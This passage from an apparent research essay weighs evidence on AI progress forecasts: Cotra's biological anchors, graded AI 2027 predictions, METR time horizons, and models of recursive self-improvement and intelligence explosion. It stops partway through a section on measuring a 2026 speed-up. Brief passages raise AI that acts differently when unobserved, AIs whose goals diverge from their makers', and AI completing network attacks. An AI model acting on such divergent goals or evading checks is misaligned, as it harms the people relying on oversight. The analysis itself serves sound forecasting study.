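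Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the leaps came from the scoring. If a grader accepts only a perfect ten-symbol answer, a model that gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, will score *p*<sup>10</sup>. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues graded arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the curves became much smoother. They also found that over 92 percent of the apparent leaps in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

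This explains many of the curves, but sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A person who needs a correct sum gains nothing from nine correct digits out of ten. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported tasks on which models did no better than chance until their training error fell below a certain point, even under smoother scoring. The same models' progress can thus look smooth or jumpy depending on the score, so a theorist who predicts either pattern should choose the score before seeing the results.

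### Cotra's biological anchors

Papers on AI often begin by saying that progress has been fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, observes that few people say exactly how fast, or whether anyone predicted it. The most ambitious early attempt to forecast from trends was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. Cotra assumed that AI would match people once developers could supply enough computation to train it, so she had to estimate how much computation that would take and how quickly the supply was growing.

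Cotra based the first estimate on analogies with biology. One version, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, starts with a machine that performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. She assumed about ten operations for each parameter (an adjustable number that a model learns in training), which gives 10<sup>15</sup> parameters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had about 10<sup>11</sup>. She then used the results of past projects to estimate how much computation training a model that large would take. Another version used the total computation in all the animal brains that evolution produced on the way to humans. Cotra took a weighted average of these estimates.

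She estimated the supply by multiplying the growth in spending, the growth in computation per dollar, and algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. The product is the growth in "effective compute". Her central estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was in the 2050s.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander uses later data to find which parts of Cotra's Bio Anchors model failed. Cotra and Davidson, who extended her model, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less predicted the huge build-out of data centres. Their main error was on algorithmic progress, which they expected to be about 30 percent a year but which was about 200 percent in the later data. On a logarithmic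 scale, this accounts for roughly three quarters of the error in their forecast of effective compute growth.

Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. The actual models are more complicated than this calculation, but the effect is similar. When John Crox put the newer figures from Epoch AI into Davidson's version, its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

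Cotra had based the low figure mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's performance halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 68 percent a year. She adjusted this downward because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad goal. Even the unadjusted 68 percent was far too low. Later work found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model.

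Cotra's critics draw different conclusions from the failure. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that an elaborate model might depend on one or two guesses, and had mentioned algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-safety researcher, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges. Cotra had given less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider typical. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have offset a higher figure for algorithmic progress by changing something else in the model. Alexander answered that she had little choice because there was only one suitable study to use.

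Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such shift has happened. He sees only two changes in AI's trends: training runs began growing faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that AI could complete began rising faster around 2024. The second change came with test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation before it answers. Some readers think test-time compute is the sort of new approach Yudkowsky meant. In any case, judging by current forecasts, he was right that human-level AI would probably arrive before the 2050s.

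Alexander sees the corrected date of 2030 as a success for the method, since repairing one or two inputs gives a forecast that would have looked prescient in 2020. Crox used measured values rather than choosing them to produce a particular date, so the correction is better than fitting a theory to a known result. But the date matches only what many people now believe, because nobody has yet built the AI that the model was about. The success so far is in predicting the inputs.

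Even the corrected input is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is about a three- to fourfold improvement a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year. It looks at the models that reach a given level of ability with the least computation, and it includes improvements made after the main phase of training. These estimates partly measure different things, so a forecaster has to decide which one to use in the forecasting model.

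### AI 2027 and other graded forecasts

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month scenario with many figures so that their forecast would be easy to check. In the scenario, AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year at the time, but their median dates were somewhat later, so progress slower than the scenario may still be close to what they expected.

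*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, so a rise expected to take 6.5 months took about ten. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. As the scenario said, coding agents had become useful and consumer agents had struggled to find users. But the scenario had its leader three to nine months ahead, and the leading American companies were at most about two months apart. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested about 75 percent of the predicted pace.

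The grade depends on how the grader combines the items. Averaging the individual predictions in February would have given 75 percent, and the median was 84 percent. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative than capability, so they averaged over categories instead. The grade also depends on the scenario's baseline. The item on uplift, or how much AI speeds up work, scored only 17 percent. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the graders had changed their minds about the level of uplift, and much less because uplift had grown slowly. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, explains that it made its estimate for early 2025 before a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. That estimate was too high, so the scenario's baseline was wrong.

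On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's contribution to the speed of research was now five months ahead of the scenario. This does not replace the 75 percent, because it concerns a different quantity, and progress can be behind the scenario on benchmarks while ahead of it on research speed. The new figure also relies on METR's new estimate of the pace at one company, Anthropic, which had redacted the most important data behind that estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

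Forecasters who didn't write scenarios mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, and later checked their forecasts about AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups had also thought AI was less likely than not to reach the scores it did on three well-known benchmarks by the middle of that year.

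If we treat the two groups' views as rival theories, the Olympiad result favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. It would favour someone who had given it a 50 percent chance over the experts by a ratio of nearly 6. These results are evidence against the belief that AI would improve slowly, but much weaker evidence for or against a theory of catastrophe, since a person can expect both rapid progress and little danger.

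Other track records are harder to interpret. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Readers can't judge this 48 percent success rate without knowing how likely each outcome seemed beforehand, because it would be impressive if the outcomes looked unlikely but poor if everyone expected them.

### METR's time horizon

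Most benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, which makes it hard to follow a trend for years. METR's time horizon avoids part of this problem by measuring the length of tasks that models can complete. In the paper that introduced it, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on research and software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time people need. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, regardless of how long the model took.

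The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted a possible speed-up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the estimate of this faster rate rested on only six data points. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. Its results table gives three doubling times, which differ because they cover periods that begin in different years.

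The choice of window has a large effect on any forecast. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 12), or about 3.8, so the three trends give these results:

| Models included in the fit | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 12 to 167 hours |
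|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | about 750 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | about 500 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | about 340 days |

Starting from February 2026, AI would reach a month-long horizon in early 2028, mid-2027 or early 2027, depending on the window of data used to fit the trend. All three dates come from the same measurements, and the data alone can't settle which is best. There is reason to use the shortest window if test-time compute changed how AI improves, and the longest if 2024 brought a one-off gain or a few lucky points produced the bend. *METR Time Horizons* treats the fast trend as credible but forecasts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies devote a sizable share of their computing power to reinforcement learning and can no longer increase that share so quickly.

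The gap remained in later data. Poleg's chart of METR's results, which runs to April 2026, shows doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) settled on current doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

The measured doubling time depends on the tasks as well as the window. METR's January revision changed the post-2023 doubling time from 165 to 131 days, mostly because it used a different set of tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. The series since 2019 also mixes old and new estimates, because METR did not test its three oldest models on the new tasks and kept their old values.

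The measurements are least certain for long tasks. METR had measured how long people take on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes, a gap of about two doublings, or most of a year of progress at the post-2023 rate. By May 2026 the strongest models were too capable for the task suite to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, the series could not show whether the trend was continuing, speeding up or slowing down. Some people have extended the series using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, but this assumes that the two measures will keep moving together.

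In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds that AI completes much shorter tasks inside AI companies than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI; Anthropic had not released comparable data. On OpenAI's internal work, the horizon (the length of task AI can complete) at an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Naam argues that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can mark, which selects for tidy problems. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a 12-hour horizon means AI can do any 12-hour job half the time. It is weaker evidence about the long-run rate of growth, since it covers only a few months and METR's series covers years.

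### What a straight line leaves open

Anything that doubles at a constant rate appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but several other kinds of growth also look straight over a short stretch. For example, three quantities could each double five times in about 820 days, with the first taking the same time for every doubling, the second taking 10 percent less time for each doubling than for the one before, and the third taking 10 percent more. In that time, the second and third would never differ from the first by more than about 25 percent. METR's ranges for single models are much wider than that, so no one could tell the three apart from its data.

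The next ten doublings take about 1,640 days on the straight path, 3,440 days on the slowing one and 770 days on the accelerating one. The accelerating quantity goes to infinity about a year later, so it is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, and its first five doublings looked ordinary. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people strongly disagree about how much of this acceleration to expect in time horizons, and that the answer can change a forecast enormously. They also don't know what horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In April Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the required horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

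The theories of Christiano, Hanson, Yudkowsky, and Narayanan and Kapoor all allow for benchmark scores to rise steadily while people still do most of the AI research, so the steady trends from 2019 to 2025 do little to favor one theory over another. The trends do count against predictions that AI would stall, and against a version of foom in which the sudden rise should have come at a level of ability that AI has already passed.

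How much harm an AI system can do also depends on what its operators connect it to, what safeguards they use and how it tends to behave when nobody is checking. A time horizon measures none of these, so a capability chart alone can't show how dangerous a system is. The *AI 2027* scenario includes claims about whether its AIs share their makers' goals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had far less evidence for grading these than for grading the claims about revenue and benchmark scores.

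Danger could rise faster or more slowly than benchmark scores. Suppose an attack on a computer network requires 100 consecutive correct steps. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the attack in about 37 percent of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete it in about 90 percent. Their scores on a benchmark of single steps would barely differ. Better security could cancel the gain by adding steps or by catching the first mistake. Danger can also rise suddenly without any change in benchmark scores, for example if a company gives an existing model access to the internet.

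## What does it show that no intelligence explosion has happened yet?

Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and nobody has observed one since. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, takes this as strong evidence against the theories of catastrophe that depend on an explosion. He writes that experiments in self-improvement have produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. People developed all the major new model designs of 2023 to 2025. AI companies have also spent more and more to sustain progress, whereas El Louadi would expect each improvement to take less effort if AI were taking over the work. Defenders of these theories often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He replies that sixty years without an explosion require "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

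He is right that the absence of an intelligence explosion is evidence against Good's theory, but its strength depends on how likely an explosion by now would be if the theory were true. For most of those sixty years no computer could do AI research, so the lack of an explosion then is almost no evidence against the theory.

### Dates and conditions

Suppose that, on one theory, an explosion is certain to happen between 2009 and 2038 and is equally likely in each of those thirty years. Eighteen of the years will have passed by the end of 2026, so the probability of no explosion by then is 12/30, or 0.4. On a rival theory, an explosion never happens, so that probability is 1. Someone who started with even odds between the two theories, and saw no explosion by the end of 2026, would then have odds of 0.4 to 1 for the first theory. Its probability would have fallen from 50 percent to about 29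 percent, which is a substantial drop but far from a refutation.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted a technological singularity between 2005 and 2030, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* If the prediction is spread evenly over those 26 years, it gave a 4/26 probability of no singularity by the end of 2026. Someone who started with even odds on the prediction should now give it about 13 percent. The drop is smaller for someone who always expected the singularity near the end of the window. El Louadi's sixty years without an explosion would count heavily against a theory that gave one the same chance every year, though it would be odd to think that one was as likely in 1970 as in 2025. At 3 percent a year, the probability of sixty years without an explosion is about 0.16, which would lower even odds on the theory to 14 percent.

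Many theories tie the explosion to a milestone rather than to calendar years. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one in which AI must first become good enough at coding and AI research to automate that research. Within a few months, it can create its own training data and develop a learning method as efficient as a person's. Less than a year after automating its own improvement, it can transform the world. Until AI fully automates the research, the probability of seeing no explosion is 1 under both this theory and the "never" theory. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so even odds between the two theories stay even however many years pass before then.

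AI research had not been fully automated by the autumn of 2026, so the theory did not yet predict an explosion. According to Naam, Anthropic's chart of its research shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 percent of tasks and completing none of them autonomously. Once AI research is fully automated, years without an explosion will count as evidence against the theory. If the theory gives an explosion an 80 percent chance within two years of full automation, and none occurs in that time, a 50 percent confidence in the theory would fall to about 17 percent.

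If a defender of the theory also predicted when full automation would arrive, its absence can count against her timetable, though not against her claim about what full automation would cause. Suppose she gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2025, while a more sceptical forecaster gave it 10 percent. Its failure to arrive by then favours the sceptic's forecast by a factor of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8.

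A theory may also imply that research should speed up before AI automates all of it. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* explains why the speedup could stay small until late. If AI does half of the tasks in AI research as well as people do, the researchers can move to the other half, which is loosely like doubling their number. At 90 percent, it is like having ten times as many researchers. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of tasks that AI has taken over. Going from nothing to 26 percent multiplies the effective staff by only 1.35, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it. A defender of the theory can therefore expect little visible change until AI has taken over nearly all the tasks. But if AI ever does 90 percent of them and research is no faster, that will seriously count against her theory well before full automation.

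El Louadi argues against theories with a threshold by pointing to scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. These laws have held smoothly over more than six orders of magnitude, and he finds no bend where self-improvement took over. But a scaling law doesn't describe how fast researchers find better methods, which is where an explosion would begin. His chart of "observed" progress couldn't have shown a bend either, because he calculated the line from two smooth formulas, one for the growth of computing power and the other a scaling law, instead of plotting measured results.

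### Returns to AI research

The absence of an explosion is therefore weak evidence against threshold theories. Better evidence would come from observing the feedback from AI self-improvement directly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more capable an AI becomes by using its existing abilities to improve itself.

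A simple formula shows why the returns matter. Let *x* be the ability of an AI that improves itself, and suppose *x* grows at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *x*<sup>*p*</sup>. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential. If *p* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *x* reaches infinity at a finite date. Only this third case is an intelligence explosion, although the AI improves itself in all three.

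I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. A post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, objects that machine design may be like chess, in which returns diminish. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence at time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. The author finds diminishing returns very plausible because of complexity theory, but admits that nobody can know for sure.

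El Louadi argues from the historical record that research spending is bringing diminishing returns. He compares a rise in that spending from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year with a fall in the yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025. But gains on any test have to shrink as models approach a perfect score. A rise from 50 to 66 percent removes about a third of a model's errors, and so does a rise from 88 to 92 percent. We would also expect higher total spending if an explosion were close. Cunningham and colleagues point out that self-sustaining progress would probably make investment in chips and data very profitable, so companies would invest more.

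The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a stronger version of this argument, which Noahpinion summarises. They find that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more than the one before. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives friction as another reason for diminishing returns. As a company puts more agents and computing power into a problem, it gets more repetition and loses more of the benefit.

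This doesn't settle whether an explosion will happen, because AI can get better at finding ideas while ideas get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which change is faster. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects AI to improve faster. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where people can check answers and AI systems can practise thousands of times. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Patel also calculates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a person. Research as a whole would speed up less. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, doing the other half fifty times faster makes the project just under twice as fast.

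### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure both halves together. Their basic tool is the elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay the same. For example, if 1 percent more researchers make 0.5 percent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train an AI of a given ability. Algorithmic efficiency affects further discoveries in two ways. Existing discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder, and a separate elasticity measures this effect. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. The strength of this feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If 1 percent more efficiency gave 2 percent more capability, and 1 percent more capability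 gave 0.3 percent more discoveries, the loop's strength would be 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the elasticities of the two loops add up to more than 1. Their sum corresponds to *p* in the formula above. The direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies have found that it is below 1 in software and AI algorithms too. An acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's help with research.

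To apply this to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three quantities, which must exceed 1:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Data on past models suggest that the index rises by about 6.5 points whenever effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so the last quantity is 6.5. The middle quantity must therefore be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point has to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic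 would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

Their best estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the earlier model gave no gain, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent a point. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that the time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. On that rule, the loop would sustain itself if each doubling of the horizon roughly doubled research productivity, but at 9 percent a point, five points would multiply productivity by only about 1.5.

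The inputs are too uncertain for much confidence in the result. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and two of them, in a research note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The required gain also changes a lot with the growth rates:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Research gain needed per ECI point |
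|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (their calibration) | 3-fold | about 15 percent |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | about 7 percent |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | about 25 percent |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate that they themselves cite. If it is right and nothing else changes, the 9 percent gain is already enough. The sixfold growth in research effort is hypothetical, but effort may well be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

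The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. If the first eight points had each added 3 percent and the last eight 15 percent, the average would be the same, but the loop would now be right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point has been rising. Their result is evidence that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest models.

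### Naam's estimate

Naam thinks the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the central figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply only about 1.7 times. Different estimates of how much AI helps researchers could explain much of this gap. If AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive over those 16 points, instead of four times, productivity would have risen about 2.5 percent per point, and the loop would have to be about six times stronger.

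Naam has reasons to think that AI helps less than people report. In OpenAI's data on its own research, the models succeeded without human help only 86 percent of the time, even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Automating a research programme would mean linking many such tasks over weeks or months. If a project needed 20 such steps in a row and nobody corrected mistakes, a model with that success rate at each step would finish about one project in twenty.

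In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers whether companies could make up for this by running many agents. He finds that large groups of agents can solve many problems faster but help much less with harder ones, and that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly. Models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains. He also says there is less experimental data on this than he would like, and that the gains may change.

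OpenAI's data support the claim that AI can't yet do research on its own. They are weaker evidence about how strong the feedback loop is, because AI can speed up research a great deal even while people still correct its work. Naam accepts that autonomous self-improvement will probably arrive at some point, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

### Several weak loops, and growth short of infinity

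These estimates mostly concern software research, but revenue creates another feedback loop. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. A 2026 paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and others works out when sectors that feed one another can sustain an acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI. Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can do so together. The calibration above puts the research loop at about 0.56, so the loops that run through revenue would have to add another 0.44 to sustain an acceleration. Nobody has good estimates of these loops. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than research on software.

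An acceleration could also fade because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each take 50 units of work, and AI cuts the work in one of them by a factor of a hundred. The total falls from 100 to 50.5, and further progress on that process can save at most another 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", most likely where people can check results easily. A spurt that ends would look like a failed explosion, but it would be evidence about the process AI had not sped up more than about the feedback loop in general.

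Even a feedback loop whose elasticity stays above 1 need not lead to an explosion in the strict sense, where growth becomes infinite in finite time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. For example, growth that follows d*x*/d*t* = *x* ln *x* is faster than exponential but never infinite. Its elasticity is 1 + 1/ln *x*, which is always above 1 but falls towards it as *x* grows. If *x* starts at *e* (about 2.7), it reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three, and it stays finite at every later date. The lack of a vertical curve would be no evidence against a theory that predicts this kind of growth.

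Ord also points to what he calls the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. An improvement to an AI can't help build the next AI until developers have tested the improvement, trained it into a model and put that model to work. This limits how fast the feedback can act, however strong it is.

### Passing the critical point unnoticed

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model of AI research. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, in which an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. His "recursive reproduction number" is

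R = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. *χ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and release. *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder as AI improves. If R is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink.

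If *a* = 3, *χ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 2, then R is 0.75, and the effect of a small gain dies away. If a company gets better at testing AI-written ideas and using them in its next model, so that *χ* rises to 0.8, then R becomes 1.2 and the same gain grows, even though the AI is no cleverer than before. On Burtsev's account, the critical point therefore need not coincide with any particular level of ability, so a theorist who watches for human-level AI may be watching the wrong thing.

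Progress can also be fast while R is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more people and buying more chips speeds up the gains but also brings the harder problems sooner, so R stays the same. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as it had been before October 2025. That speedup would not by itself show that R had passed 1.

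The opposite case matters more for interpreting the absence of an intelligence explosion so far. Burtsev compares four scenarios that differ only in *a*. On his scale of ability, today's AI is at 0, general human-level AI (AGI) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8, and the limit of the present approach at 1. The reproduction numbers below follow from his formula.

| Scenario | R at the start | R at its peak | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
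|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| *a* = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| *a* = 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| *a* = 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| *a* = 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the fastest scenario, R is far above 1 from the first day, but solving Burtsev's equation with these settings puts AI only about 4 percent ahead of the no-feedback path after one year and about 21 percent ahead after two. Measurements as noisy as METR's would not detect a 4 percent difference, even though superintelligence is less than four years away by then. In the *a* = 3 scenario, R passes 1 and falls back below it well before AGI, so there is no obvious takeoff, although the brief period above 1 leaves AI permanently ahead.

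Burtsev stresses that the scenarios are not forecasts. He had no direct estimates of *a*, of how *χ* changes or of how quickly research gets harder, and he chose the baseline speed so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback. Amplification would be visible sooner in a field that already moves quickly than in these slow-starting scenarios. With *a* = 6, a small lead grows by about 4 percent a year at the baseline speed and by about 13 percent a year at four times that speed. The generation time limits how fast gains can grow. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, small gains can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much a company spends.

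Under this model, the absence of an intelligence explosion so far is still evidence against a large R that has lasted for many cycles, because such a loop should have become obvious by now. It is very weak evidence against a loop that passed the critical point in 2026. A threshold theorist who uses this reply should say how many cycles she would wait before giving it up, because otherwise she could use it indefinitely.

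In Burtsev's model of several laboratories that learn from one another, R can also be above 1 for the whole network while it is below 1 at every laboratory. Suppose each of three laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.2 from each of the other two. The combined R is 1.1. In his simulations, an open network of this kind goes from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while laboratories that share little take 6.1 years and need more research effort. An observer with perfect data from one company could therefore still miss a self-amplifying loop.

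### Data that would tell the cases apart

Faster progress on benchmarks could come from more chips, from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research but not enough to sustain itself, or from a loop that has become self-sustaining. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what happens to progress when the other inputs stay the same. If the cause is mainly spending, progress should slow when spending stops growing. A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating progress even then, at least until research became too hard, and each improvement in AI's research ability would do more than the last to produce the next one.

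AI companies hold most of the relevant data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the computing power used for models trained since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces, and how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They found no data on the share spent on running these AI systems. Burtsev would also ask for the length of the development cycle, the share of AI-generated gains that reach the next model, and how much laboratories gain from one another's advances.

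The most direct evidence would come from a company giving its newest model to some randomly chosen research teams and an older model to others, with the same number of people and chips, and comparing how much they improve its algorithms. If the models were five ECI points apart, the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues implies that the teams with the newer model would have to be about twice as productive for the loop to sustain itself. A 20 percent gain would be far too small. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether the gain was growing, and whether it came from ideas that improve whole models or from narrow optimisations that soon run out.

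Such experiments can slow a company's research, because the company has to keep its best tool from some of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much easier but rougher alternative for one part of the problem. A company could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, or with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, computing power is the bottleneck, and even a very large supply of automated researchers might not set off an intelligence explosion.

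## Did AI progress speed up in 2026, and was AI the cause?

If AI is starting to speed up AI research, the effect should appear first at the companies that build the best models and use them most. In early 2025 there was no clear sign of it, and in the best experiment on the subject, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI. In the spring of 2026, one unusually strong model suggested that progress might be speeding up. In November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason.

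The speed-up and its cause need separate evidence, since benchmark scores would also rise faster if a company had simply bought far more chips.

### How to measure a change of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that each model has an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

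score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *k* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *k* that best fit all the scores together. If a new model gets nearly everything right on the old tests, its results on harder ones can still show how far ahead it is. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes models it has not released.

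The best scores on this scale have risen in roughly straight lines. By Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, a rise of 15 points a year means that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and a rise of 29 points means about 87-fold. Doubling the slope therefore doubles the exponential growth rate of effective compute.

To estimate a change of slope, an analyst can fit a line with one bend in it:

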